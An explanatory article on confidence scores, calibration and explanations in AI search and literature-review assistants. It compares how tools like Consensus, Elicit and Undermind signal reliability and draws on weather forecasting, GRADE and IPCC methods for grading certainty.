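# Confidence scores and explanations in AI search and research assistants

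## How an AI research assistant answers, and what a confidence score is

An AI research assistant is a tool that searches for sources and uses them to write an answer or a literature summary, usually with links to the sources. Examples include AI search engines and tools for scientists that search only academic papers. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, writes the answer. Most research assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool fetches documents relevant to the question and passes them to the model so that it doesn't have to rely on its training alone. A deep research agent is a research assistant that searches many times over several steps before it writes. *DRACO* (2026), a set of test tasks drawn from requests to the search company Perplexity, describes the end product as "a structured and cited report".

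The reader of such a report can see where it came from but usually not how likely it is to be right. A confidence score would show that likelihood. In *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision*, Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold (2026) looked for confidence scores in five tools with literature review functions and found none. Their result raises the questions of what a good score and an explanation of how the tool arrived at it would look like, why tools leave both out, and what readers should do with a generated summary in the meantime.

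### From question to cited answer

Suppose someone asks whether recent research shows that a daily afternoon nap improves memory in people over 65. (The question and the nap studies below are invented.) Tools handle such questions differently, and many companies don't publish the details. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes every step in a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, so that tool is a convenient example.

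**Query rewriting.** A language model turns the question into search queries. Scholar QA's model writes one version for a keyword search and another for a search by meaning, and it converts any limits in the question, such as a range of years, into filters. Deep research agents also split the question into sub-questions. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes some agents that write all the sub-questions at once, which is fast but ignores how one may depend on the answer to another, and others that write them one at a time, which can carry an early mistake through the whole chain. In the nap example, the model might take "recent" to mean the last three years. The largest trial is six years old, so the filter would exclude it from the search, and the answer would not mention the filter.

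**Retrieval.** The queries then go to an index, a searchable store of documents. Scholar QA searches more than 100 million abstracts by keyword. It also searches about 286 million short passages from 11.7 million full-text papers, both by keyword and by embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so "nap" and "daytime sleep" have similar embeddings. Scholar QA fetches at most 256 passages and 20 abstracts.

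The full texts come from open-access papers. Suppose a paywalled trial reports its memory results in a table and never mentions memory in its abstract. The search will probably miss it, and the reader has no way of noticing, because the reference list contains only what the search found. A search's coverage is the share of the relevant literature it finds. Even the engineers who build these tools can struggle to see why a search misses relevant material. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an account of the Research feature in its Claude models, reports that users complained of agents missing "obvious information". The engineers could not diagnose the cause until they added a full record of each agent's steps.

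**Ranking.** A second model scores each passage for relevance to the question and sorts the results. Scholar QA keeps the top 50. The score reflects subject matter, so a small study without a control group can outrank a careful trial if its wording is closer to the question. The problem is worse on the open web. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages designed to rank high in search results, over academic PDFs. Adding advice on source quality to the agents' instructions helped. Ranking matters because irrelevant or misleading passages easily lead a language model to a wrong answer, as Shi and colleagues point out.

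**Reading.** Scholar QA's model goes through the papers one by one, copies exact quotes relevant to the question, and drops any paper that has none. The model can still misread an exact quote. For example, a paper's introduction might include the hypothesis that "napping may protect memory in later life", and the experiment might then find no effect. If the model treats the hypothesis as a finding, the summary is wrong even though the quote is accurate. Fluent prose easily blurs such distinctions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists nine kinds of content that a trustworthy synthesis should keep apart, including direct observations, the authors' hypotheses, findings that only one laboratory supports, and the reviewing system's own conclusions.

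**Writing.** The model drafts an outline, sorts the quotes into its sections and writes the sections in order. If no quote fits a section, Scholar QA's model writes that section from what it learned in training and marks the text as "LLM Memory". Singh and colleagues first restricted the model to the quotes, but when the search found little of use, the tool discussed the quotes it had without answering the question.

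Writing from memory is one cause of hallucination, in which a language model makes something up and presents it as fact. The model can invent a finding, a number or an entire paper. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) says that general-purpose AI systems, when asked for evidence, "often cite irrelevant work or invent sources outright". A reader can catch an invented paper by searching for it. It is harder to spot an invented detail, such as participants napping for exactly 30 minutes, in an otherwise accurate sentence with a real source.

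**Attaching citations.** Scholar QA's model adds citations as it writes. Anthropic's system writes the report first, and then a separate agent goes through the text and the documents to decide where citations belong. Either method can attach a citation to the wrong sentence. For example, a statement about naps and memory in people over 65 might link to a study of university students. Because the link works and the study is real and on the same topic, a reader would have to open it to notice the mismatch.

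A deep research agent repeats several of these steps, and what it finds in one round shapes what it searches for in the next. Anthropic's engineers warn that a single failed step can send an agent down an entirely different path. The finished report may read just as well as it would have if the step had succeeded.

### What a confidence score is

A confidence score is a number or label for how likely an answer is to be right, under a stated definition of "right". It can apply to a whole answer or to a single claim, which is one checkable statement within the answer. The nap summary might contain forty claims, some reliable and some not, and a single score would hide the difference.

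The phrase "in a stated sense" is easiest to understand from weather forecasts, which have given the public percentages for decades. Marsh (2007), in *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, explains that when the US National Weather Service forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain, it means a 30 percent chance that at least 0.01 inch (a quarter of a millimetre) will fall at a particular point during a particular period, typically 12 hours. Anyone with a rain gauge can check afterwards whether it did.

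An assistant might put "80%" next to the claim that napping improves memory in people over 65. The number could be the chance that the cited study reports this or the chance that it is true, which differ because a study can report a result that later turns out to be wrong. It could also be something else, such as the model's internal certainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes two sets of instructions that ask a model to put a score between 0 and 1 after every sentence. One set asks how certain the model is that the sentence is factually correct. The other asks how certain the model is internally, "regardless of whether it is factually correct". The scores have the same format, so a reader who saw a 0.9 could not tell which instructions had produced it.

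### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, explains that over a large sample, rain forecast with a given probability should occur with that frequency. Of all the days with a 30% forecast, about 30% should be wet. Likewise, of all the claims that a research assistant scores at 80%, about 80% should be right. A single case proves very little. Even a good forecaster will sometimes see a dry day after an 80% forecast, and one false claim scored at 80% is likewise no evidence of a bad score.

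Overconfidence means that stated confidence is higher than actual accuracy. In an example from ECMWF, rain falls on only 80% of the occasions when the forecast gives it a 100% probability. Forecasts can also be underconfident, for example when rain follows a 60% forecast 90% of the time.

A score can be well calibrated and still be of little use. Imagine a town where it rains on three days in ten, and a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every single morning. Over a year her calibration is perfect, and nobody learns when to carry an umbrella. Her forecasts lack discrimination, the ability of a score to separate the cases that turn out one way from those that turn out the other. Her colleague announces 90% before every wet day and 60% before every dry one. His calibration is terrible, but his discrimination is perfect, and townspeople who work out that "60%" means dry will never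 get wet. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research makes the same point in its guide *Forecast verification*: a forecasting system can successfully separate one type of outcome from another even if its forecasts are wrong. (The guide's word for calibration is "reliability".)

A research assistant can also be perfectly calibrated without showing the reader which claims to check. If 70% of its claims are right, it can simply attach "70%" to every one. A useful score needs both calibration, so that claims scored at 70% are right about 70% of the time, and discrimination, so that doubtful claims get lower scores. It should also cover claims that somebody might doubt. JWGFVR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is high in quality but has almost no value. High scores on textbook facts would have similarly little value.

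### Signals that readers may mistake for a confidence score

A language model can sound sure of itself about anything. Tone is still the most tempting substitute, because people who know what they are talking about tend to sound sure. Researchers who study this therefore measure tone separately from correctness. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) includes instructions for rating how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100, without using any outside knowledge of the subject. A short, decisive answer with no hedging should score close to 100. "Napping has no effect on memory" and "napping doubles memory" would both score near the top, even though they cannot both be true.

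Citations are more useful than tone because readers can check them. But a citation shows only that the tool linked a sentence to a source. It doesn't show that the source says what the sentence says, which is usually called source support, or that the source is right. Five citations after a claim may refer to five independent studies, or to one study and four articles that repeat it.

The relevance scores from the ranking step look most like confidence scores because they often run from 0 to 1. Most readers never see them, though a developer might be tempted to display them. *Best Practices for using Rerank*, a guide from Cohere, which sells ranking models, advises against reading much into them. The scores depend on the query and are meant to put documents in order. The guide warns that a document with a score of 0.91 is not necessarily twice as relevant as one with a score of 0.04. In Cohere's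 models up to version 4.0, a long document takes the score of its best-matching chunk, so one good paragraph can raise the whole paper's score.

Cohere advertises "calibrated relevance scores" for its newest model, but a calibrated score still measures only relevance. A flawed trial of napping is as relevant to the question as a sound one. A study that contradicts the claim also scores high, and that score is hardly a reason to believe the claim.

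### What explainable AI means for a research assistant

Explainable AI is a broad label that Dathe and colleagues use for systems that can explain their rationale to users, describe their own strengths and limits, and give some idea of how they will behave in future. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 publications, note that researchers often use "explainability", "transparency" and "interpretability" interchangeably. They also distinguish explanations of an entire model from explanations of one result. Readers of a literature summary mostly need the second kind. Zhang and colleagues stress that users must be able to scrutinise what a system produces to make informed decisions. For a research assistant, this suggests defining an explanation as an account of how the tool reached an output that a user can act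 on.

A score explanation names the inputs that produced a confidence score and describes how the tool combined them. Suppose the nap summary gives its main claim a score of 60% and adds this explanation, also invented: "Of the three trials found, two support the claim and one contradicts it. The search covered only open-access papers." The reader then knows to open the contradicting trial and to search a database that includes paywalled journals. An explanation such as "This score reflects a careful analysis of many sources" would not tell the reader what to check.

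The explanation also has to be faithful, meaning it names what actually influenced the output. If the 60% was the language model's own guess, and the model wrote the sentence about the three trials afterwards because it sounded reasonable, a reader who opens the third trial is checking something that did not affect the score.

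## Which certainty and explanation features current tools offer

Dathe and colleagues listed six features that would help a reader judge a generated answer, and looked for them in You.com, ChatGPT, Consensus, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Consensus searches only academic papers. The other four are general assistants that can also search the web. A feature counted only if it was built into the tool. This matters because most chatbots will add a percentage to an answer if the user asks for one, and that percentage may mean very little.

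### A checklist for any research assistant

A reader can check any tool for the six features in a few minutes, ideally by asking it a question they already know something about.

| Feature | What to look for | How many of the five tools had it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | A number for how likely the answer is to be correct | 0 |
| Explanation of the score | An account of what went into the number | 0 |
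| Checkable sources | Links that let the reader check the answer by hand | 5 |
| Named databases | The databases or other collections that the tool searched | 0 |
| Progress display | A view of what the tool is doing during the search | 4 |
| Export with search details | A download that records the search date, databases, keywords and model | 0 |

DeepSeek was the one tool without a progress display. Its tick for checkable sources is generous, because it listed none until the rater asked for them.

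Some features matter more than others. A progress bar is reassuring during a search but may leave users nothing to check afterwards. Named databases and exported search details let a second person see where the tool looked. Someone who wants a few papers to start with doesn't need these details, but they are essential for a systematic review, a study that sets out to find and assess all the research on a question and has to document its searches. Alfred Wallace of the University of North Dakota has built a rubric for AI search tools that lets users change the weight of each criterion. In *AI academic search needs better frameworks for understanding and evaluation*, the Singapore librarian Aaron Tay explains why this is preferable to a fixed scoring scheme.

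### One psychology question, asked twice

Dathe and colleagues also tested the five tools on a real question, whether emotional contagion, the tendency to take on other people's emotions, works differently in people with borderline personality disorder. The team already had a list of 38 relevant papers. Between November 2025 and January 2026, one rater asked each tool the question twice, in separate conversations and without follow-up prompts. The rater used the deep search modes of ChatGPT, Consensus and You.com.

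A source counted as usable if it existed, came from a credible scientific journal or conference, had passed peer review and fitted the question. DeepSeek gave no sources, so the comparison excludes it.

| Tool | Sources listed | After removing duplicates | Usable | Overlap between the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You.com | 82 | 23 | 19 | 17.6% |
| ChatGPT | 17 | 9 | 7 | 25.0% |
| Perplexity | 71 | 68 | 15 | 11.8% |
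| Consensus | 50 | 50 | 14 | 28.0% |

The length of a reference list was a poor guide to its value. Fewer than a third of the sources from Perplexity and Consensus were usable, mostly because the rest were off topic. All 50 papers from Consensus were scientific, but the rater judged 36 of them too far from the question. You.com listed 82 sources, but only 23 were distinct, and 19 of those were usable. Even those 19 papers could cover at most half of the team's own list.

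The overlap figure is the number of sources that appeared in both runs, divided by the number of different sources that appeared in either. If Consensus returned 50 papers each time, its 28% means that 22 papers appeared in both runs and 56 in only one. Two people who asked the same question would each have seen 28 papers that the other did not. Their answers might still have agreed, since the comparison covers only the source lists.

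These numbers come from one rater and one question, and relevance is partly a matter of judgement. A second rater might have accepted more of the papers from Consensus, and most real users would have refined a disappointing search. ChatGPT was also tested with GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models. The checklist results are more reliable because it takes little judgement to see whether a screen shows a confidence score, although a company can add one at any time.

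### Highlights that miss the relevant passage

Some tools highlight the passage behind an answer, a simple form of explanation, so that readers don't have to search a long paper for it. Between June and August 2025, Dathe and colleagues rated the highlights in five tools that answer questions about uploaded PDFs, using a scale from 1 to 5. A tool scored 5 if everything it highlighted was relevant and included the information in the answer. It scored 1 if it highlighted a whole page or section, or missed the relevant information.

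ScienceOS and ChatPDF scored 3, Humata scored 2, and AskYourPDF and PDF.ai scored 1. Some highlights fell on reference lists. ScienceOS occasionally marked a different page from the one it cited, and PDF.ai often highlighted apparently random text, even when it had given no answer.

The answers were better than the highlights. Apart from AskYourPDF, the tools scored 4 overall for agreement with the paper, so a correct answer could easily come with a useless highlight. A reader who finds nothing relevant in the marked passage can't conclude that the answer is wrong. They have to look for the evidence themselves, and Dathe and colleagues suspect that searching the paper by hand may be faster.

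The team also asked questions that the papers could not answer. ChatPDF and PDF.ai usually reported that the information was missing, and scored 4 or 5. The other three scored 1 because they tended to answer from outside the document without naming a source. PDF.ai was the best tool at reporting missing information but one of the worst at showing its evidence, so one good feature is little reason to assume that a tool has others. Here too, a single rater scored each tool, and all five ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

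### Better records of the search

By late 2026, some tools did better at naming the databases they search and exporting search details. Elicit, an assistant that finds papers and extracts data from them, was not in the test. In 2026 it adapted its systematic review feature to PRISMA 2020, a reporting standard for such reviews. In its announcement, Elicit names the collections users can search, including PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov and its own collection of 138 million papers. The tool exports the search strategies and a diagram of how it narrowed down the results. The company says keyword searches are fully reproducible but acknowledges that its search by meaning is less so. The feature is part of the Pro, Scale and Enterprise plans.

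Consensus got a "no" in both rows of the checklist, but it does show part of its search. Tay's *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* (2025) follows one run of the tool's Deep Search mode. Twenty queries produced 1,004 hits, and following citations added 43 papers. Removing duplicates and papers without abstracts left 714, and a relevance filter left 573. The tool then picked the top 50 with a ranking that it does not explain. Users can open each step and read the queries. The checklist should add a row for whether readers can see the queries that a tool ran.

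Tay also repeated some searches within minutes of the first run. The rankings changed slightly, but the top 10 to 20 papers overlapped strongly. This is compatible with the low overlap in the other test, because if two lists of 50 share 22 papers, the shared ones may well be near the top.

Undermind, another assistant for academic papers, showed almost nothing of its search process when Tay reviewed it in 2025. The company has since redesigned the product, as Tay describes in *Undermind.ai platform has been revamped with the Undermind Projects Feature* (2026). Users can now divide a broad topic into several searches and keep the search summaries next to the reports. This gives them more of a record than before, but it may not be enough for someone else to repeat the search.

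General deep research agents from OpenAI and Google browse the web much as a person would, as Tay points out, so there may be no single database to name. A log of every query and every page the agent opened, including pages it did not cite, would be a useful equivalent. Dathe and colleagues finished testing ChatGPT and Perplexity in January 2026 and did not test Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot. Anyone who relies on the research modes of these four tools would do well to run the checklist on the current version.

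### Meters that count papers

The Consensus Meter is the feature that looks most like a confidence score. For a yes-or-no question, it sorts the papers the search found into "yes", "possibly", "mixed" and "no", and shows the percentage in each group. Clarkson University's *Some tips on using Consensus* (2026) lists the same four categories, so the basic design has not changed.

In one of Tay's examples, the meter shows 94% "yes" on whether certain personality traits influence career success. This means that Consensus sorted 16 of 17 papers into the "yes" group, though it would be easy to misread it as a 94% chance that the traits have an influence.

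The meter gives every paper the same weight. Suppose that 16 trials with 20 participants each find that napping improves memory, and that one trial with 3,000 participants finds no effect. The meter would again show 94% "yes", even though the large trial has more than nine times as many participants as the other 16 combined. This method is called vote counting, and Tay notes that specialists in systematic reviews largely abandoned it decades ago. It also ignores how large an effect each study found, and it is vulnerable to publication bias. Studies with positive results are more likely to be published, so "yes" papers can accumulate whether or not napping improves memory.

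Consensus does offer details that help a careful reader correct for some of this. SMU Libraries, at the university where Tay works, asked it whether chess training improves children's academic performance. The meter showed seven studies for "yes", two for "possibly", four for "mixed" and four for "no". Tay points out that none of the "yes" studies had a top-tier design, such as a randomised trial or a systematic review, while the more negative conclusions clustered among studies that did. A reader who opened the details would probably lean towards "no", even though the meter alone shows "yes" in the lead.

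Consensus would have to test its meter on many questions with known answers to find out whether it is calibrated. OpenAI's customer story *Consensus uses GPT‑5 and the Responses API to complete weeks of research* (2025) mentions internal tests of accuracy and citation traceability but gives no calibration figures for the meter.

Deep Search reports also colour their citations by the meter's categories, with green for "yes" and red for "no". Green shows only how Consensus classified the paper, although it looks like a mark of approval. If the tool misreads a negative study as positive, the study's citation will also be green.

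Scite, a citation index, counts how many of the passages citing a study support it, contrast with it or merely mention it. This helps readers find criticism of a particular paper. But the tally depends on a model classifying each passage correctly and on other researchers having tested the finding, so a new study with no supporting citations may still be sound. Like the Consensus Meter, the tally summarizes what researchers have written and doesn't give the probability that a finding is true.

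### Accuracy figures for a whole tool

Some companies publish accuracy figures for their tools, and the early ones were simple. Ought (2022), the organisation that first developed Elicit, advised users to think of Elicit's output as about 80–90% accurate. Elicit's *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed* gave a rule of thumb of around 90%. A single rate for all output has no discrimination, meaning that it doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

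Elicit's 2026 figures are more detailed. On the company's blog, Prasad compared its systematic review feature with 994 reviews from Cochrane, which is known for rigorous reviews of medical research. The search found 95% of the studies in the published reviews. When the tool screened papers by their abstracts, it kept 97% of those that belonged in the review and, according to Elicit's announcement, correctly rejected 93% of the others. When it screened full texts, it kept 99.5% of the relevant papers but rejected only 70% of the irrelevant ones. Data extraction was 96% accurate.

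A user looking at one screening decision needs a slightly different number, the percentage of decisions of that kind that are right. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a conference abstract with almost identical results for full-text screening, reports that the AI was right 99.1% of the time when it rejected a paper but only 81.2% of the time when it kept one. A reviewer with limited time should therefore check the papers that the AI kept. Counting each kind of decision separately gives a crude form of discrimination between more and less reliable decisions. The percentages would change with the material. If a smaller share of the papers were relevant, a larger share of the kept ones would be mistakes.

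Results also vary between tests. *Evaluating the AI Tool Elicit as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* (2025) compared Elicit with human reviewers on 602 data points from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions. Elicit got 81.4% right and the humans 86.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The newer figure of 96% may reflect a better version of the tool, easier data or different scoring. Someone starting a review on a new topic cannot know which figure is closer to the accuracy they will get.

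All of these percentages measure whether the tool handled the papers correctly, but the papers may be wrong. According to Elicit's help pages, the tool summarises bad studies the same way it summarises good ones.

Undermind reports on its product page, *AI built for scientific literature*, that its search found 73% of the relevant papers after ten minutes, averaged over 23 research goals. Web search agents built on recent OpenAI and Anthropic models found between 29% and 39%. The comparison is useful for choosing a tool but less useful for judging an individual search, which may have found nearly everything or missed half.

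A coverage estimate for each search would solve this problem, and Undermind has explored one. In an early white paper that Tay mentions, the company modelled how a search's coverage of the relevant literature grows as it evaluates more papers. According to the model, a search had probably found 80–98% of the relevant papers after evaluating about 150 to 300. Tay calls this "a big 'if'". The later average of 73% is another reason for caution, although the two figures may not define a relevant paper in the same way. To turn the model into a calibrated coverage score, Undermind would have to compare its estimates with the true coverage on topics where the full literature is known.

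### Quotes, quality labels and refusals

Elicit offers some of the most detailed explanations of individual answers. According to an email from Elicit to its users, they can click on part of a long answer in high-accuracy mode to see the quotes that support that claim. Another email introduced an "Explanation" section, which describes how the tool used the quotes to reach its answer. Together, these features let readers check the support for each claim without searching a whole paper.

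Elicit provides quotes and written explanations, but it doesn't seem to have a confidence score for them to explain. In November 2026, its help centre listed articles on subjects such as paper sources, exports and why the same question can produce different answers, but none on confidence scores. The written explanation may not be faithful, so readers should treat the quotes as evidence to check and the explanation as a guide to reading them.

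Undermind says on its product page that "Every citation is verified." This could mean that the cited paper exists, or that it supports the sentence that cites it. A tool can guarantee that a paper exists by checking the reference against its own index, but checking for support requires interpreting both the paper and the claim, where mistakes are much harder to rule out.

Consensus also labels the quality of its sources. It ranks journals with SciScore, a program that checks whether papers report good practices such as randomisation and blinding. Papers from journals in the top half get the label "rigorous", and those from the top tenth "very rigorous". Tay objects that even the most rigorous journals publish weak studies, some of which they later retract. The label is based on the journal's percentile, so "very rigorous" does not mean that a paper has a 90% chance of being right. A language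 model assigns the labels for study design and sometimes gets them wrong.

Some tools also abstain from answering when they find too little evidence. Consensus does this if no relevant study meets its quality threshold, according to OpenAI's customer story, and it did so when Tay tried a question on which no literature existed. Elicit says it prefers giving no answer to giving a wrong one. Abstention filters out some of the worst answers, but among those that remain, one that barely met the threshold looks the same as one with overwhelming evidence behind it.

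EBSCO, which sells research databases to libraries, lists a confidence threshold for AI responses among its safeguards. The system presumably has to score each response to apply the threshold, but users may never see the scores. If they don't, they learn only that the answers they receive met the threshold. Developers can already add such scores to their own applications with tools like Cleanlab's.

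## Choosing what the score should measure

A developer who adds a confidence score to a research assistant first has to decide what the score should measure. In an invented example, a tool gives each of 100 claims a score of 80%. A librarian checks the cited papers and finds that 92 of the claims match them. Ten years later, better studies show that only 60 of the claims are true. The scores were too low as estimates of whether the claims match the papers, and too high as estimates of whether they are true.

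### Four possible targets

Suppose a summary of research on napping contains the sentence "A daily afternoon nap improves memory in people over 65", with a link to a trial of 48 volunteers. (The sentence, the trial and the scores are invented.) A score could measure at least four things, and the sentence would score very differently on each.

| Target | What counts as right | Who could judge it | Score |
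|---|---|---|---|
| Source support | The cited paper reports what the sentence says | Anyone who can follow the paper | 95% |
| Truth of the claim | Napping really does improve memory in people over 65 | Nobody yet, perhaps researchers after larger trials | 55% |
| Certainty of evidence | Trained reviewers would give the whole body of studies the same grade | Reviewers who have read the studies | Low |
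| Coverage | The search found the stated share of the relevant studies | Someone with a complete list of them | 50% |

The sentence scores 95% for source support because the volunteers were all over 65 and the nappers did better on a memory test. The remaining 5% allows for a misreading, which can be hard to spot even when every number appears in the source. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems that automate meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from separate studies. One system had to report deaths within 90 days in a stroke trial but instead gave deaths in hospital, 42 among 178 treated patients. The 90-day figures were 68 among 177. Searching the paper for "42" would not have revealed the error, so a proper check has to cover the outcome and the time point as well as the number. A reader who sees a low score for source support can usually resolve the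 doubt by opening the paper.

The 55% for truth is little better than a coin toss, because the result of one small trial may be a fluke. Most readers probably want this number most, since it bears directly on whether to take up napping. It is also the hardest to check, because a company could test its scores on older questions that later research has settled, but nobody can mark today's open questions yet. The claim is also vague, so whoever marks it has to decide in advance whether it would be right if nappers remembered just one extra word from a list of 100.

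Certainty of evidence is low here because the napping trials are small and have flaws. Findings with strong evidence are usually true, but some turn out to be false. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) used a list of 395 once-standard medical practices that randomised trials later overturned, and graded the apparent evidence before the reversal as high for nearly all of them. A finding can also be true when the evidence for it is weak, so napping may well improve memory even if nobody has run a good trial. Reviewers can judge certainty before the truth is known, and a reader who sees "low" should treat the finding as provisional.

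Coverage is the share of relevant trials that the search found, so it is the same for every sentence based on that search. Here the tool found four of the eight relevant trials, so coverage is 50%. This is a proportion, not a probability. To express confidence in the search, the tool would need to report something like "a 90% probability that the search found at least half of the relevant trials".

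Measuring coverage requires a complete list of relevant studies, and the closest substitute is usually a thorough expert review. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system for drafting clinical guidelines against the studies that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had included in its own guidelines. The full system, with experts checking its work, found 88.85% of them, while a single GPT-4.1 agent found 79.80%. How much the missing studies matter depends on what they are. The conclusion may stand if the four missing napping trials resemble the four that the tool found, but it may not if the missing trials include the two largest, in which case the reader should search another database before relying on the summary.

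### What an average hides

A developer might want to merge the four results into one number. If the tool converts the grades of certainty to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so that "low" becomes 40%, the average for the napping sentence is 60%.

Suppose the same summary also says that people get less deep sleep as they age, and cites a paper that barely mentions the subject. This claim gets 20% for source support, 90% for truth, 80% for certainty of evidence and 50% for coverage, which also averages 60%. The first claim needs softer wording and a wider search, while this one is probably true and needs a better citation. A reader who sees only "60%" can't tell which problem to fix.

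The average can't be calibrated either, because there is no event whose frequency anyone could compare with it. It can also rise without any claim becoming more likely to be true. For example, if the developer makes the model copy its sources more closely, source support goes up and so does the average.

### How medical reviewers grade certainty

Medical reviewers have had explicit rules for grading evidence for more than two decades. The standard system in guideline development is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 120 organisations endorse or use. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as confidence that the true effect "lies on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range".

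Reviewers give the evidence for each outcome one of four grades: high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and other studies of treatments start at low. Reviewers then lower the grade if they find any of five problems:

- **Risk of bias:** the studies have flaws in their design or conduct. In the invented napping trials, volunteers knew which group they were in, so the nappers may have tried harder on the test.
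- **Inconsistency:** the results differ between studies and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the studies address a slightly different question, for example because they tested students.
- **Imprecision:** the range of plausible effects is too wide.
- **Publication bias:** studies with disappointing results may have stayed unpublished.

Each problem can lower the grade by one or two levels. In the napping example, reviewers take off one level for risk of bias and another for imprecision, because the results are consistent with anything from no benefit to a large one. This lowers the grade from high to low. Reviewers can also raise a grade, for example if the effect is very large.

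Statistics help with some of these judgments. *Effectiveness of Psychological Treatments for Problematic Use of Internet, Video Games* assessed inconsistency using measures of how much results varied between studies. Assessing indirectness required comparing the people, treatments and outcomes in the studies with those in the review's own question.

*Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* sets out how to word each grade for a treatment that lowers a risk. The treatment "reduces" the risk with high certainty, "probably reduces" it with moderate certainty, and "may reduce" it with low certainty. At the lowest grade, the effects are "very uncertain". The claim about napping should therefore be that a nap *may* improve memory. A research assistant could make this correction without showing a number.

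A GRADE rating has no fixed meaning until reviewers choose a threshold for the effect, because the same data can be rated differently against different thresholds. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The pooled estimate was 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) of 6 to 52 fewer. If the question is whether the drugs prevent any deaths, reviewers don't lower the grade for imprecision, because every value in the interval is a reduction. If the question is whether they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, reviewers lower it, because the interval includes values on both sides of 10. With a threshold of 5, they don't lower it, because the whole interval is above 5. A research assistant that displays "high certainty" should therefore also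 state the threshold.

GRADE is also a demanding model for a research assistant because its ratings should rest on a systematic review. A tool that found four of eight trials can grade only those four. Writing "low certainty, from the four trials found" would be more honest than presenting the grade as if it covered the whole literature.

### Confidence and likelihood in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, distinguishes the strength of the evidence from the probability of an outcome. Its 2007 assessment defined "very high confidence" as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) dropped this numerical definition and warned against reading confidence as a probability.

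Under the IPCC's rules, a team of authors first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. More evidence and more agreement generally lead to higher confidence, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. There is no formula, so the team has to explain its judgment in the text. Likelihood has a separate scale, on which "likely" means a probability of 66–100%, "very likely" means 90–100%, and "about as likely as not" means 33–66%.

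A coin toss shows why both scales are useful. Anyone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A person who knows nothing about napping might also say "50%" when asked whether it improves memory, but only because they don't know, and the next good trial could change their estimate a lot. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" for a lack of knowledge, but to describe the evidence and the agreement instead.

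Under the guidance, authors who give a probability for an event are expected to have high or very high confidence in that estimate. A research assistant could follow the same rule. If it has found one small trial, "limited evidence" is more informative than "55%", which looks like the result of a calculation.

### Language models as GRADE raters

Several teams have tested how closely AI systems match human GRADE ratings. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes a semi-automated tool that applies an adapted version of GRADE. On 115 Cochrane reviews, the tool agreed with human raters 63.2% of the time. Its kappa was 0.44, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

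Lin and colleagues compared their system's ratings with NICE's own in ophthalmology. The full system, in which experts settled disagreements between AI agents, matched the final grade 86.06% of the time, compared with 68.78% for a single GPT-4.1 agent. Because the full system relied on experts, the lower figure better indicates how a research assistant using that model might have performed without expert supervision.

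Xie and colleagues report the widest gap between the parts of a rating and the total. Their system judged the five GRADE problems in 100 analyses, each from a different published review, and matched the human reference 80.2% of the time. But it correctly gave the total number of levels to lower the rating by in only 55 analyses. The other systems were correct in between 31 and 45. The two researchers who wrote the reference answers agreed on 94.5% of their ratings before discussing them, so the task is not too subjective for people to agree on.

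Some gap is expected because each judgment adds another chance of error. If five independent judgments each have an 80% chance of being right, all five are right only about 33% of the time. The final grade can still be right when some judgments are wrong, because one problem rated too harshly may cancel out another rated too leniently. A user who sees only the final grade would not notice these mistakes.

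Risk of bias was a weak point in two of these tests. The semi-automated tool's accuracy was 0.73 for risk of bias and 0.97 for checking the number of participants. Lin and colleagues' full system matched NICE on 82.8% of risk-of-bias ratings and 92.24% of imprecision ratings. Judging imprecision mostly means comparing numbers, whereas the sign of a flaw in a trial is often a detail missing from the paper. In a sound trial, the staff who enrol patients can't find out which group the next patient will join. The GPT-4.1 agent often rated the risk of staff finding out as low simply because the word "sealed" appeared, as in sealed envelopes, while experts noticed that other details were missing.

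Newer models may do better. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human ratings of the overall risk of bias, while GPT-3.5 and o3-mini reached only about 0.42 to 0.44. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, so a tool that matched one team perfectly would still disagree with another. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* puts even the higher figures for agreement between reviewers at only about 80%.

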